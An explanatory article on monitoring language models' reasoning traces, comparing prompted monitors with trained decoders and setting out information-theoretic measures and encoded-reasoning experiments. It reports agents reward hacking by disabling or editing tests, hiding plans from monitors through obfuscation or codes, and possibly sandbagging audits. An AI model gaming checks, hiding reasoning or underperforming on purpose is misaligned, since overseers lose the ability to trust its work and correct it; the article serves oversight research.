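# Trained decoders and human-legible monitoring of AI reasoning traces

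## Why a monitor that finds nothing is ambiguous

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. For example, a model fixing a software bug may write several paragraphs about what the failing code does and which file to open next before it edits the file. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

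According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading a model's reasoning trace for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers invest in this method alongside their other safety measures, but acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour.

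A second language model usually reads the trace. A prompted monitor receives the trace with an instruction in ordinary language, such as "decide whether the programmer cheated", and returns a verdict. It has not been trained on traces with known answers. It reads roughly as a person would, so it depends on the trace being human-legible, that is, understandable without learning a code. A trained decoder is a predictor fitted to many traces, each labelled with what the model that wrote it went on to do. It picks up whatever in the text correlates with the behaviour. If a model writes "perhaps" more often before it cheats, a decoder can use that, though a person would not recognise the word as a sign of cheating.

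When a monitor finds nothing, usually nothing is wrong, but sometimes the model misbehaved and the monitor missed it.

### The experiments of 2025

Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In coding tasks, for example, the score often depends on unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) can pass by fixing the code or by disabling the tests, and if the score depends only on the test results, it gets the same score either way.

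*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (March 2025), reports two sets of experiments on this at OpenAI. The first took place while the company was training its most advanced reasoning model at the time, a relative of o1 and o3-mini. GPT-4o, a weaker programmer, read the agent's work with a simple prompt to check whether the "student" had edited the tests, skipped them or hardcoded something to pass.

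During that training the agent found two hacks that spread to nearly every task. One was to call `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run. The other was to raise an exception named `SkipTest`, which kept the tests from running properly. Both leave a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could count them afterwards with a text search and compare the results with GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o flagged 95% of these hacks when it was given the trace as well as the actions and outputs, and 60% without the trace. The difference was widest for `exit(0)`, at 93% against 40%. Precision, the share of alarms that the text search confirmed, was 77% with the trace and 81% without it. These precision figures are rough because the monitor was meant to flag every sort of cheating and the search covered only two.

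A weaker model could monitor a stronger one because the stronger one wrote its plans down. In one trace, the agent noted that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could make a verification routine always return "true". In another, it wrote "Let's hack". Baker and colleagues attribute the plain language to the fact that models learn first from human text. On their account, the traces that help most with a task are therefore likely to be in human language too, and reinforcement learning then strengthens them.

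If a monitor catches hacks this well, a developer might be tempted to include its verdict in the training score. The researchers tried this in their second set of experiments, using a less advanced agent. They left the test files open to editing but told the agent not to touch them. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after they reversed the agent's changes to the tests. This time the monitor, GPT-4o, was given only the trace. Under the ordinary score, the agent learned to edit the tests, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then changed the score to reward an attempt only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag it.

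The agent under this pressure produced more honest solutions and cheated less than the ordinary one. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall (the share of cheating it flagged) fell to near zero. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for a general audience, prints a trace from each agent. The ordinary agent wrote that it could define a function to skip all tests, and did so. The agent under pressure wrote a long diagnosis of a counter that seemed to go up at the wrong moment, then replaced the test's check with a statement that does nothing. The diagnosis includes, near its end, the phrase "or test adapted to behavior", which can be read as a compressed form of the plan or as a stray thought.

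The experiment does not settle whether the plan was hidden in the text or missing from it. GPT-4o was the only reader, and Baker and colleagues left trained monitors to future work. They describe the agent as hacking without reasoning explicitly about the hack, which would mean that the plan was no longer in the text. Disabling a test is also easy enough that a model may not need to write out a plan first. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that nobody showed the model using the suppressed trace for computation. The experiment's results date from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the models several times, but it is still unclear what it means when a monitor finds nothing.

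### Where the information can be

Suppose an agent has to fix a date-parsing function that fails one test, the one for 29 February. The agent weakens the test until it passes and leaves the function unchanged. A monitor reads the trace and reports no cheating. Any of the three invented traces below could have led to that report.

In the first, the information is **encoded**:

> To begin, the parser fails on 29 February. The offset table looks suspicious. Check the month lengths, make the change, run the suite.

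Suppose this model opens with "To begin" in runs where it later weakens a test and with "First" in runs where it repairs the code, and that its later steps draw on that opening. The plan is then in the text, but a reader would have to compare many traces with the corresponding edits to notice it. Baker and colleagues give cruder examples, such as an acrostic that carries a message in its initial letters and a trace in French that a monitor can't read because it knows only English. The French example shows that legibility depends on the reader, since anyone who knows French could read the trace.

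The information may also be **overlooked**, although it stands there in plain words:

> The parser fails on 29 February. Rewriting the offset table would take a while. Loosen the assertion in the leap-day test so that any date passes, then clean up the imports and add a docstring.

A hurried reader could mistake this for routine maintenance. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in the first OpenAI experiment. Baker and colleagues show two hacks that it missed, even though its written reports mention the suspicious behaviour in both cases. In one, the agent called `exit(0)` but also wrote some working code, and the monitor classified the whole as correct. In the other, the monitor's report mentioned the skipped tests but treated them as covering only optional features.

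How many hacks a monitor catches depends heavily on which model is used. Given the same prompt and records, GPT-4o caught 95% of the hacks, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, caught 12% and often failed to return a verdict. Since the records were the same, the 83-point gap came from the monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, expect that with current models most of a monitor's error comes from this sort of misjudgement and less from an inability to interpret the trace.

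Finally, the information may be **absent**:

> The parser fails on 29 February. Look at the offset table. Check the month lengths. Run the suite again.

In this case, the model writes the same sort of text whether it goes on to repair the function or weaken the test. It settles on one or the other in its internal computation, or only once it starts the edit. Sometimes the model never put the choice into words, and sometimes training has taught it to stop doing so, which is called suppressed reasoning.

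Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) explains why suppression can be very hard to see from outside. OpenAI had discovered that some of the models grading its training runs had accidentally had access to the traces, and its checks found no clear damage. The review largely accepts this, but describes a scenario that the published evidence does not exclude. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked those attempts down, the model would learn to leave such remarks out. The rest of its traces would stay the same, so the score on a general test of how well a monitor can read them would not change. The reviewer tentatively puts the chance that the training suppressed concerning remarks of some kind at about 3%.

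### Comparing two readers

A monitor's report alone cannot distinguish the three cases, but a second monitor can narrow them down. Baker and colleagues reason that if one monitor fails to predict the behaviour from the trace and another succeeds, the information was in the trace and the first monitor could not read it. A trained decoder can serve as the second monitor. In the date example, its builders would collect several thousand traces, label each by whether the agent weakened a test, train the decoder on most of them and evaluate it on the rest. The decoder could learn what "To begin" means and that talk of loosening assertions is associated with cheating. It could learn nothing from the third trace, because the text does not vary with the behaviour.

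A decoder or monitor succeeds, in the sense used here, only if it predicts the behaviour in new cases better than the task prompt alone would allow. Cheating is more common on some tasks than others, so a decoder that predicts it may only be recognising the task from the trace.

| | Prompted monitor succeeds | Prompted monitor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained decoder succeeds** | The information is in the trace and legible. | The information is in the trace, but encoded or overlooked. |
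| **Trained decoder fails** | The information is in the trace and legible; the decoder is probably poorly trained. | The information may be absent, or both readers may be too weak to find it. |

These interpretations are provisional, and those in the right-hand column need the most care. When only the decoder succeeds, the result does not show that the trace contains a code. The obvious next step is to improve the monitor, with a stricter prompt, a vote over several verdicts or a stronger model, and see how much of the gap closes. If a better ordinary reader can recover the information, the original monitor merely missed it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) compares a decoder trained on coded loan summaries with a reader familiar only with normal ones. Having that reader rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised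 its accuracy from 47.8% to 65.2%, so part of the apparent gap came from underestimating what the reader could do.

When both the trained decoder and the human-legible monitor fail, it is reasonable to guess that the information is absent from the reasoning trace. But Baker and colleagues point out that the lack of any successful monitor does not prove this. The decoder may have seen too few examples, or the code may be too complex for it.

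In the lower left cell, the monitor finds a plan that the decoder misses. This can happen even though only the decoder was trained on labelled examples, because a large language model has a broad knowledge of software and English that a small classifier fitted on a few hundred traces lacks. The labels may also cover too few kinds of cheating. In OpenAI's frontier run, GPT-4o caught an agent decompiling a reference solution that someone had left in the task by mistake. A decoder whose only examples of cheating were `exit(0)` and `SkipTest` might well have missed that. The cell is useful as a check on the decoder. If the decoder misses a plan that the monitor can read in the trace, its failure to find plans in other traces is poor evidence that they contain none.

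The comparison also requires someone to know what the model did. Baker and colleagues could check this by restoring the original tests and rerunning them. For many kinds of misbehaviour no such check exists, so there are no reliable labels for training a decoder or scoring either reader.

### What a developer can do about it

A plan that the monitor overlooked is the easiest to recover. Baker and colleagues used the first monitoring prompt they tried, and they think it very likely that simple changes would have improved it. An encoded plan is harder to recover because the reader must already know the code or learn it from labelled examples. The model that wrote the trace may be able to decode it, and Baker and colleagues suggest using a second copy of that model as the monitor, if one can rule out collusion between the copies.

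If a trace does not contain the relevant information, a larger monitor or more labels will not help, and a developer who mistakes this absence for poor reading by the monitor will waste money on monitors. The information has to come from somewhere else. In the 2025 experiment, it was plainly visible in the agent's edits, which the researchers had deliberately withheld from the monitor. It may also be in the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each word. Developers can also try to keep the information in the trace in the first place, which is why OpenAI advised in 2025 against strong training pressure on traces.

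*AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (Financial Express, 2026), citing OpenAI's documentation of GPT-6 Astra, reports that some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, only calls to software tools. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. It bases this forecast on two proxies that it calls imperfect: how much a model can do without writing a trace, and how well it can control what it writes there.

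## How to measure the information a reader can use

Comparing two readers of the same trace requires a measure of how much information each gets from it. The standard measure is mutual information, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. It works well for questions about what a text contains, but it doesn't account for how hard the content is to extract.

Four symbols recur below. X is the prompt, Z the reasoning trace, O the output (the model's final answer or action) and Y the attribute that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the agent weakened a test. The entropy H(Y | X) measures how uncertain Y is for someone who has seen only the prompt, and H(Y | X, Z) measures how uncertain it remains once that person has seen the trace too. Mutual information is the difference:

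$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, so a trace that settles the question contains 1 bit of information about it.

### Why Shannon information is not enough

Shannon's definition of mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent to illustrate the problem. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because a reader with infinite computation could decrypt them. Their other example is RSA, a public-key encryption scheme. With infinite computation, a reader can work out the plain text from the encrypted text and the reverse, so both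 have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, even though a person can use only the plain text.

Suppose an agent plans to weaken a test and writes the plan in a strong cipher. The mutual information between the trace and the cheating stays as high as before, but the prompted monitor does no better than guessing from the prompt alone.

Shannon's theory also has a rule, the data processing inequality, that no computation on a text can increase its mutual information with something else. Decrypting or translating a trace therefore adds no information by this measure, although a monitor may need it. In OpenAI's first experiment, for example, a text search could identify the hacks from the agent's code alone, so by Shannon's measure the trace added no information about them for a reader who had the code. Yet GPT-4o caught far more of the hacks with the trace, which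 stated in English what GPT-4o had trouble seeing in the code.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a set of permitted predictors, which they call a predictive family, V. The family might consist of all simple classifiers that count words, or of everything a certain language model can do with a prompt. Each predictor reads its input and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Its penalty, called the log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true value. The loss is about 0.1 nats if the predictor gave the true value a probability of 90%, 0.7 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

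The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach. Usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which it falls when the family gets the trace as well as the prompt:

$$I_V(Z\to Y\mid X)=H_V(Y\mid X)-H_V(Y\mid X,Z)$$

Xu and colleagues' original formula compares a reader who has the text with one who has nothing. For monitoring, both readers also have the prompt, so the formula measures what the text adds to a prompt-only baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops usable information beyond a baseline in this way and proves that its entropies agree with those of Xu and colleagues.

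The family has to meet one condition, called optional ignorance. For every prediction a member can make, the family must also contain a member that makes that prediction regardless of the input. The best predictor can then ignore a useless trace, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if the trace and the attribute are statistically independent.

These guarantees hold for the best predictor on average. Reading a single trace can still make a prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a per-example version of the measure that is negative when a model would have done better without its input. For example, a monitor would do worse with a trace than without it if it believed a long, honest-looking diagnosis that was followed by a weakened test.

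If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Real families are smaller, and *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that the usable amount is then less than the Shannon amount. With the prompt as a baseline, however, the trace can add more usable information than Shannon information. Suppose the prompt contains a long calculation and Y is whether the result is even. The prompt already determines Y, so the trace adds no Shannon information. But by working out the calculation, the trace creates a full bit of usable information for a reader who can't do it themselves.

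A stronger reader can have more or less usable information than a weaker one, because it predicts better both with the trace and without it, and usable information is the difference. A reader who can predict the behaviour from the prompt alone has little to gain from the trace. In one test in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, a small model gained more from fully legible traces than the larger model that had written them.

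A developer has to estimate these quantities from a finite number of traces. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the estimate if the predictors' log probabilities are bounded. One part of the limit grows with the complexity of the predictor family, and another grows with the confidence required. Both typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of traces, so quadrupling the traces halves the limit. A complex family needs more traces to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data, but a simple one may be unable to express the relationship.

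### From log loss to accuracy

Log loss is an awkward yardstick for monitors. Different language models assign probabilities in different ways, which makes the numbers hard to compare, and a developer usually wants to know how many verdicts were right or how much cheating the monitor caught. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* therefore generalises the measure. It uses a utility function u(y, c), the value of giving response c when the truth is y, and defines

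$$I^u_V(Z\to Y\mid X)=U^u_V(Y\mid X,Z)-U^u_V(Y\mid X)$$

where U is the highest average utility that any reader in the family can achieve. If a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, usable information is simply the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points. If the utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Accuracy is easier to interpret than log loss but can miss information that log loss captures. Suppose an agent cheats in 90% of its attempts at a task, and its traces fall into two equally common kinds. Cheating follows the first kind 80% of the time and the second kind 100% of the time. The best achievable average log loss is 0.33 nats without the trace and 0.25 nats with it. But "cheated" is the better guess for both kinds, so accuracy stays at 90% and the usable information measured by accuracy is zero.

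### The steganographic gap

Steganography means hiding a message in innocent-looking material. Traditional methods of detection compare a suspicious text with a reference collection of innocent ones. With reasoning traces this is circular, because one would have to know which traces are innocent in order to assemble the collection. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* avoids the problem by comparing what two readers can do with the same trace. The Receiver knows the code, if there is one. The Sentinel has similar abilities but does not know it. The steganographic gap is the difference between their usable information, and the normalised gap divides this by the Receiver's share:

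$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}},\qquad \widetilde{\Delta}=\frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}}=1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

When accuracy is the utility, the gap is measured in percentage points. The normalised gap is the fraction of the Receiver's usable information that the Sentinel cannot get. It ranges from 0 (the Sentinel gets everything) to 1 (it gets nothing). This interpretation holds only if the Receiver gains something from the trace and the Sentinel does not gain more. Otherwise the ratio may be negative or undefined.

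The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden material is for the question asked. If the two readers have to predict whether the model will weaken a test, a single hidden bit about that decision can produce a large gap, while a hidden poem of a thousand words produces none. The gap can also be zero if the trace hides a plan to disable logging, since that plan may not help predict weakened tests.

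The method also requires that researchers can capture the trace, show it to both readers, and evaluate their responses without real-world consequences. The hidden information must also affect behaviour during the test. Reasoning traces usually meet these conditions because they are text that researchers can replay to any model.

The hardest requirement is that the readers be comparable. If the Sentinel is weaker than the other reader, the gap can be positive even when the trace contains no code. The paper acknowledges that the gap cannot distinguish deliberate hiding from a less capable Sentinel, and recommends repeating the measurement with several Sentinels of different strengths. A trained decoder and a prompted monitor are poorly matched, because the decoder may have learned a code from its labelled examples, or just which plain words usually precede a weakened test.

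### How much an ideal monitor could gain

Before asking why a particular monitor fails, it helps to know how much any monitor could achieve. Anwar and colleagues answer this for a simple model of the process. The prompt leads to a trace, the prompt and trace together lead to an output, and the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output. Their ideal monitor knows exactly how likely each output is after a given trace and how to judge every output. Its uplift, δ, is its accuracy with the prompt and trace minus the best possible accuracy with the prompt alone. They prove that

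$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

with the information in nats. If a trace contains 0.005 nats about the attribute, the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so no monitor can beat the best guess from the prompt by more than 10 percentage points.

The proof starts from the fact that the ideal monitor always picks the most probable verdict, so its accuracy is the largest probability in its forecast. Seeing the trace can raise that probability by at most the total change in all the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits the total change to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The average of this divergence over prompts and traces is the mutual information.

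The bound is loose. If a task has even odds of cheating and each trace shifts them to 60–40 in one direction or the other, the mutual information is about 0.02 nats. The bound then allows an uplift of 20 points, but the actual uplift is 10. The bound is twice as large because it counts both the 10 points that one verdict gains and the 10 points that the other loses.

Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. For a yes-or-no attribute with even odds, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% at least 0.531 and 99% at least 0.919. Going from 90% to 99% takes almost as much additional information as going from 70% to 90%. A trace can therefore contain a fair amount of relevant information and still not support the near-certainty that a developer might want before acting on an alarm.

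It might seem enough for the trace to be closely tied to the output. If a model needs its trace to solve a task, the trace must contain information about what it will do. Anwar and colleagues show that this is necessary for any uplift but not sufficient, by splitting the information about the output into two parts:

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=I(O;Z\mid X,Y)+I(Y;Z\mid X)$$

The left-hand side is everything the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. On the right, the first term is what the trace reveals about the output to someone who already knows the attribute, and the second is what it reveals about the attribute. All the information may be in the first term. For instance, the date-parsing agent's trace might reveal the variable names, the order of the edits and the wording of the comments, but be equally compatible with repairing the function and weakening the test. The trace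 would then predict most of the output but be useless for detecting cheating.

Some attributes of a model's output depend on details that the model settles only after the trace. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the trace correctly describes a recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes depends on how the model's code passes a large matrix from one call to the next. Even an ideal reader could not tell from the trace whether the program would crash. A broad plan, such as hardcoding the expected answers, is more likely to appear in the trace.

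### Two sources of a monitor's error

A real monitor falls short of the ideal in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues separate. They treat the monitor as if it first forecast the output from the trace and then judged that output. The **information gap** is the average divergence between the model's actual distribution of outputs after a trace and the monitor's forecast of it. The **elicitation error** is the average divergence between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's judgement, assuming that the monitor knows the output. The monitor's overall error, measured as the divergence between the ideal verdict and its own, is at most the sum of these two:

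$$\epsilon\le \text{information gap}+\text{elicitation error}$$

The accuracy it loses relative to the ideal monitor is at most the square root of 2ε.

Suppose that after a certain trace the agent weakens the test 80% of the time and repairs the function 20% of the time. The monitor forecasts a 50% chance of each. It also misjudges weakened tests, assigning only a 30% probability of cheating even given that the agent weakened the test, though it always classifies a repair as honest. Its overall probability of cheating is therefore 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, when the correct figure is 80%. Correcting only the forecast would raise its estimate to 24%, while correcting only the judgement would raise it to 50%. The information gap is 0.19 nats and the elicitation error is 0.96 nats, so most of the error comes from the judgement.

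GPT-4o made an elicitation error in this sense when it noted the `exit(0)` call and still passed the attempt. A better prompt or a stronger monitor can reduce such errors. To reduce the information gap, a developer needs a monitor that better predicts the specific model being monitored, such as one trained on samples of that model's prompts, traces and outputs.

The sum is only an upper limit, and a large information gap may do no harm, because the gap covers the whole output, including variable names. For example, a monitor that cannot predict what the agent will call its variables, but correctly predicts that the agent will weaken the test, has a large information gap and still makes no mistakes about cheating.

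An own-model reader removes the information gap by using the model's own distribution of outputs. It gives the model the original prompt and the finished trace, has it write the output again, say 50 times, and judges the results. If 40 of the 50 outputs weaken the test, the estimated probability that the model weakens the test is 80%. This works even if nobody understands the trace, because any code in it that the model uses affects the new outputs as it affected the original. The elicitation error remains, because something still has to judge the outputs.

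This holds only if the model continues from the trace under the same conditions as before. Explaining what the trace means in a fresh conversation is a different task, and the model may fail at it. In one experiment in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography*, a model learned through training to write loan summaries whose tone depended on the applicant's nationality, but it could not identify the nationality from the summaries when asked.

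Anwar and colleagues use the same principle to estimate how much a trace reveals about the output. They sample 16 traces for one prompt and compare the probability the model assigns to an output after its own trace with the average probability across all 16. The more the output's own trace raises its probability above that average, the higher the estimate. On average, the estimate can't exceed either the true mutual information or the logarithm of 16, about 2.8 nats. Because the estimate uses the model's own probabilities, it can stay high when the trace is in a code the monitor can't read, whereas leaving relevant steps out of the trace tends to lower it. A low estimate together with a failing monitor therefore suggests that the trace omits relevant steps. A high estimate is harder to interpret, since the information may concern parts of the output unrelated to the attribute.

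### A worked example

Suppose a developer collects several thousand runs from each of two models on coding tasks like the date-parsing one. Some runs weaken a test and some repair the code. The developer trains a decoder on most of each model's traces, then evaluates it and a prompted monitor on the rest. These figures are invented:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only baseline | 55% | 55% |
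| Trained decoder | 90% | 58% |
| Prompted monitor | 62% | 56% |
| Decoder's usable information | 35 points | 3 points |
| Monitor's usable information | 7 points | 1 point |
| Gap | 28 points | 2 points |
| Normalised gap | 0.80 | 0.67 |

For the first model, the decoder gains 35 points over the baseline and the monitor gains 7, so the monitor misses 28 of the 35 points, or four fifths. This calculation uses one baseline for both readers, though strictly each should have its own. If the prompted monitor scored only 50% from the prompt, its usable information would be 12 points and the gap would be 23.

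The first model's traces clearly contain the information. If the best guess from the prompt is right 55% of the time on every task, the initial uncertainty is 0.99 bits, and by Anwar and colleagues' calculation the trace must provide at least 0.52 bits for accuracy to reach 90%. But the 28-point gap could come from a code or from plain statements that the monitor overlooked, because training would help the decoder with both.

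To separate these explanations, the developer trains another decoder only on plainly worded traces, such as traces from an earlier version of the model that people have checked. This decoder learns from labels what usually follows when a trace mentions loosening assertions, but it cannot learn a code. Suppose it scores 85% on the first model's traces. Its usable information is 30 points, of which the prompted monitor got 7. So 23 of the 28 points the monitor missed were available to a reader of plain language. A code can account for at most the other 5, and the normalised gap between the two decoders is 5/35, or 0.14.

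Even the remaining 5 points may be due to something other than a code. The first decoder was trained on traces in exactly the style of the test set, and the plain-trained one was not. If the test set contained only 200 traces, a 5-point difference could also be due to chance. If the plain-trained decoder had scored 63%, a code would be a much better explanation, but the developer would still have to check whether an unfamiliar style had lowered its score. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* reports this effect with coded loan summaries, where rewriting them in a familiar style closed part of the gap.

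The second model shows why the normalised gap should be reported with its components. Its decoder gains only 3 points, so there is little known information for the monitor to miss, yet the normalised gap is 0.67, not far from the first model's 0.80. With 1,000 test traces, the standard error of an accuracy near 58% is about 1.6 points, and a change of just one point in the monitor's accuracy moves the gap a long way. If the monitor scored 57% instead of 56%, the gap would be 0.33, and if it scored 55%, the gap would be 1. A better monitor could add no more than 2 points unless the traces contain something that the decoder also missed.

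### What a failed decoder shows

The second model's decoder may have scored 58% because its traces contain little about cheating, or because the decoder was unable to find what they contain. The score sets a lower bound on the best possible accuracy but no upper bound. Xu and colleagues' theorem does not provide one either, since it limits the error in estimating usable information for a chosen family of predictors. With enough traces, a developer can be confident that word-counting classifiers get nothing from the text, but those classifiers would still miss a code that depends on word order. In the extreme case, a trace written in a strong cipher contains the whole plan, but no practical decoder without the key does better than the baseline.

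A claim that traces lack certain information is more credible if the decoder still fails with more training data and greater capacity. The developer can train it on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 labelled traces and plot the accuracy. If accuracy is still rising at 16,000, the traces probably contain more information than the decoder has extracted. If accuracy stays at the baseline for both a small classifier and a large language model trained on the same labels, it is less likely that everyone has missed a simple pattern.

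The developer can also test the decoder by planting a signal. In a copy of the data, the developer rewrites the openings so that "To begin" comes before most of the weakened tests and "First" before most of the repairs, then trains the same kind of decoder on the same number of labels. If the decoder doesn't find the planted signal, the failure to find one in the original traces is very weak evidence that none exists. If the decoder does find it, the developer can weaken the signal or spread it over several words until the decoder stops finding it. The original null result is then evidence against codes at least as easy to find as those the decoder found, but harder ones could still be present.

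The strongest check uses the model itself. The developer takes several traces that the model wrote for the same prompt, has the model write many new outputs from each, and compares the rates of cheating. If the rate is 40% after every trace, the traces contain no information about cheating on that task, in plain words or in code. A plan hidden in a trace is useful to the model only if it changes the model's behaviour, and that change would appear in the rates. With 50 outputs per trace, each rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so detecting small differences would require more outputs.

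If the own-model reader succeeds where the trained decoder failed, the trace does contain the information. If all the readers fail, the best explanation is that the traces omit the information about that attribute on those tasks. The result does not extend to other attributes, because traces without any information about weakened tests may still contain information about a plan to copy files.

### Assumptions and admitted limits

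Anwar and colleagues assume that the attribute is a property of the output, given the prompt. This fits weakened tests, hardcoded answers and other things one can check in the output. They doubt whether the analysis applies when a monitor looks for a property of the reasoning process or of the model, such as awareness of being tested. For example, an agent might plan to cheat, fail to find a way and submit an honest repair. A monitor that reported the plan would count as wrong in this framework because the output is honest, although a developer would probably want to know about the plan.

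The uplift also depends on how predictable the behaviour is without the trace. If an agent cheats on every attempt at a task and admits it in plain English each time, the best prompt-only guess is already right every time, so the uplift is zero. Making that guess requires knowing how the agent behaves, and a developer new to the model doesn't know that. A trace with zero uplift can therefore still be legible and worth reading.

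The bounds use Shannon information, so they don't account for how hard that information is to extract. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this and use the concept of usable information to explain why a monitor that reads traces may outperform one that reads outputs, even though an ideal reader of outputs could never do worse.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* bases its definition on each reader's best achievable performance, but in practice one can measure only the performance that a particular prompt or training run brought out. Underestimating the Sentinel's performance makes ordinary text seem coded, while underestimating the Receiver's makes a code seem absent. The method also requires choosing in advance an attribute with known answers. The paper proposes a set of tests based on specific threats, but they would miss any plan outside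 those threats.

A model that knows about the audit could sandbag (deliberately underperform) as the Receiver, which would shrink the gap. The paper argues that this is harder than ordinary sandbagging, because a model that ignored its own trace would look suspicious, and it would have to know how good the Sentinel is to underperform by the right amount. Developers could keep the Sentinel's identity secret or use several Sentinels. A model that waits until after the test to act on a hidden message would defeat the method altogether.

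The gap depends on the choice of Sentinel, so a trace can count as steganographic for one reader and not for another. For oversight by people, the paper suggests fixing the Sentinel as a human reader, or as a model with roughly human comprehension. The gap would then measure how much decision-relevant information in the trace people can't use, whether or not it was hidden deliberately.

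## Experiments in which the code or the omission is known

Researchers can test whether a decoder finds a signal by planting one in a set of traces. They also apply this idea to models. They train a model to reason in a code they have chosen, or to write traces that omit how it reached its answer, and then score readers against the truth. AI researchers call these deliberately flawed models "model organisms", a term from biology for species, such as the fruit fly, that are studied for what they reveal about others.

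Knowing whether a trace contains a code or an omission removes much of the ambiguity about why a reader succeeds or fails. A reader that fails on a planted code missed information that was in the trace, while one that succeeds on a planted omission got the information from somewhere else, such as the prompt.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built an early example with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model had to answer political questions the way the user would like. The user's biography revealed their politics only indirectly, by giving a birth year and saying whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age. A model trained to answer immediately couldn't work out the user's politics, but one trained to reason first could. Roger and Greenblatt then trained a version that wrote no explicit reasoning but opened its answer with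 one of 18 stock sentences, one for each presidential election from 1952 to 2020. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972.

Across six training runs, this version matched users' views significantly more often than the one that answered immediately, although in two runs it never learned to use the code accurately. A control model that opened with a random sentence from the same 18 did no better than the one that answered immediately. The benefit therefore came from which sentence the model wrote, not from writing more words before the answer.

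### A cipher read from activations

ROT-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a model to do all its reasoning in this cipher because they could not get open models to do so by asking. They collected about 85,500 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, converted the reasoning to ROT-13, left the answers in English and fine-tuned the model on the result.

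Fang and Marks tested the model on 50 questions that each take two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it can answer Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. After converting the traces back to English and allowing for misspellings, Fang and Marks found the right person in 73.5% of them and the right state in 83.7%.

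They used the logit lens to read the traces without the key. A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations. After the last layer, a fixed conversion turns the activations into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The logit lens applies that conversion to the activations of a middle layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. In the later middle layers of this model, the result was often the English word the model was about to write in cipher. The probability of the correct English word peaked around layer 58.

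Fang and Marks then automated the decoding. They took the most likely word from the lens at each position in the trace and dropped repeats. Llama-8B, a small language model, turned the remaining words into readable paragraphs, and the larger Llama-70B graded these from 0 to 10 on how closely they matched the true reasoning. For comparison, Llama-70B also graded the unconverted cipher text and pairs of traces from unrelated questions. Text recovered from layer 58 scored much higher than text from layer 40, and averaging layers 54 to 62 barely improved on layer 58 alone. The best method used layer 58 and kept only the words the lens returned with high confidence.

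The decoded text is fluent even where it is wrong. For the question about Sally Ride, the small model added that she was born in 1951 and, at one point, that she was born in Sacramento. Neither detail was in the trace, so the model presumably drew on its general knowledge. That knowledge may also have raised the grades, because the questions are about famous people and the start of each trace restates the question. It would help less with a trace about an unfamiliar plan, and an invented detail in the decoded text could cause a false alarm.

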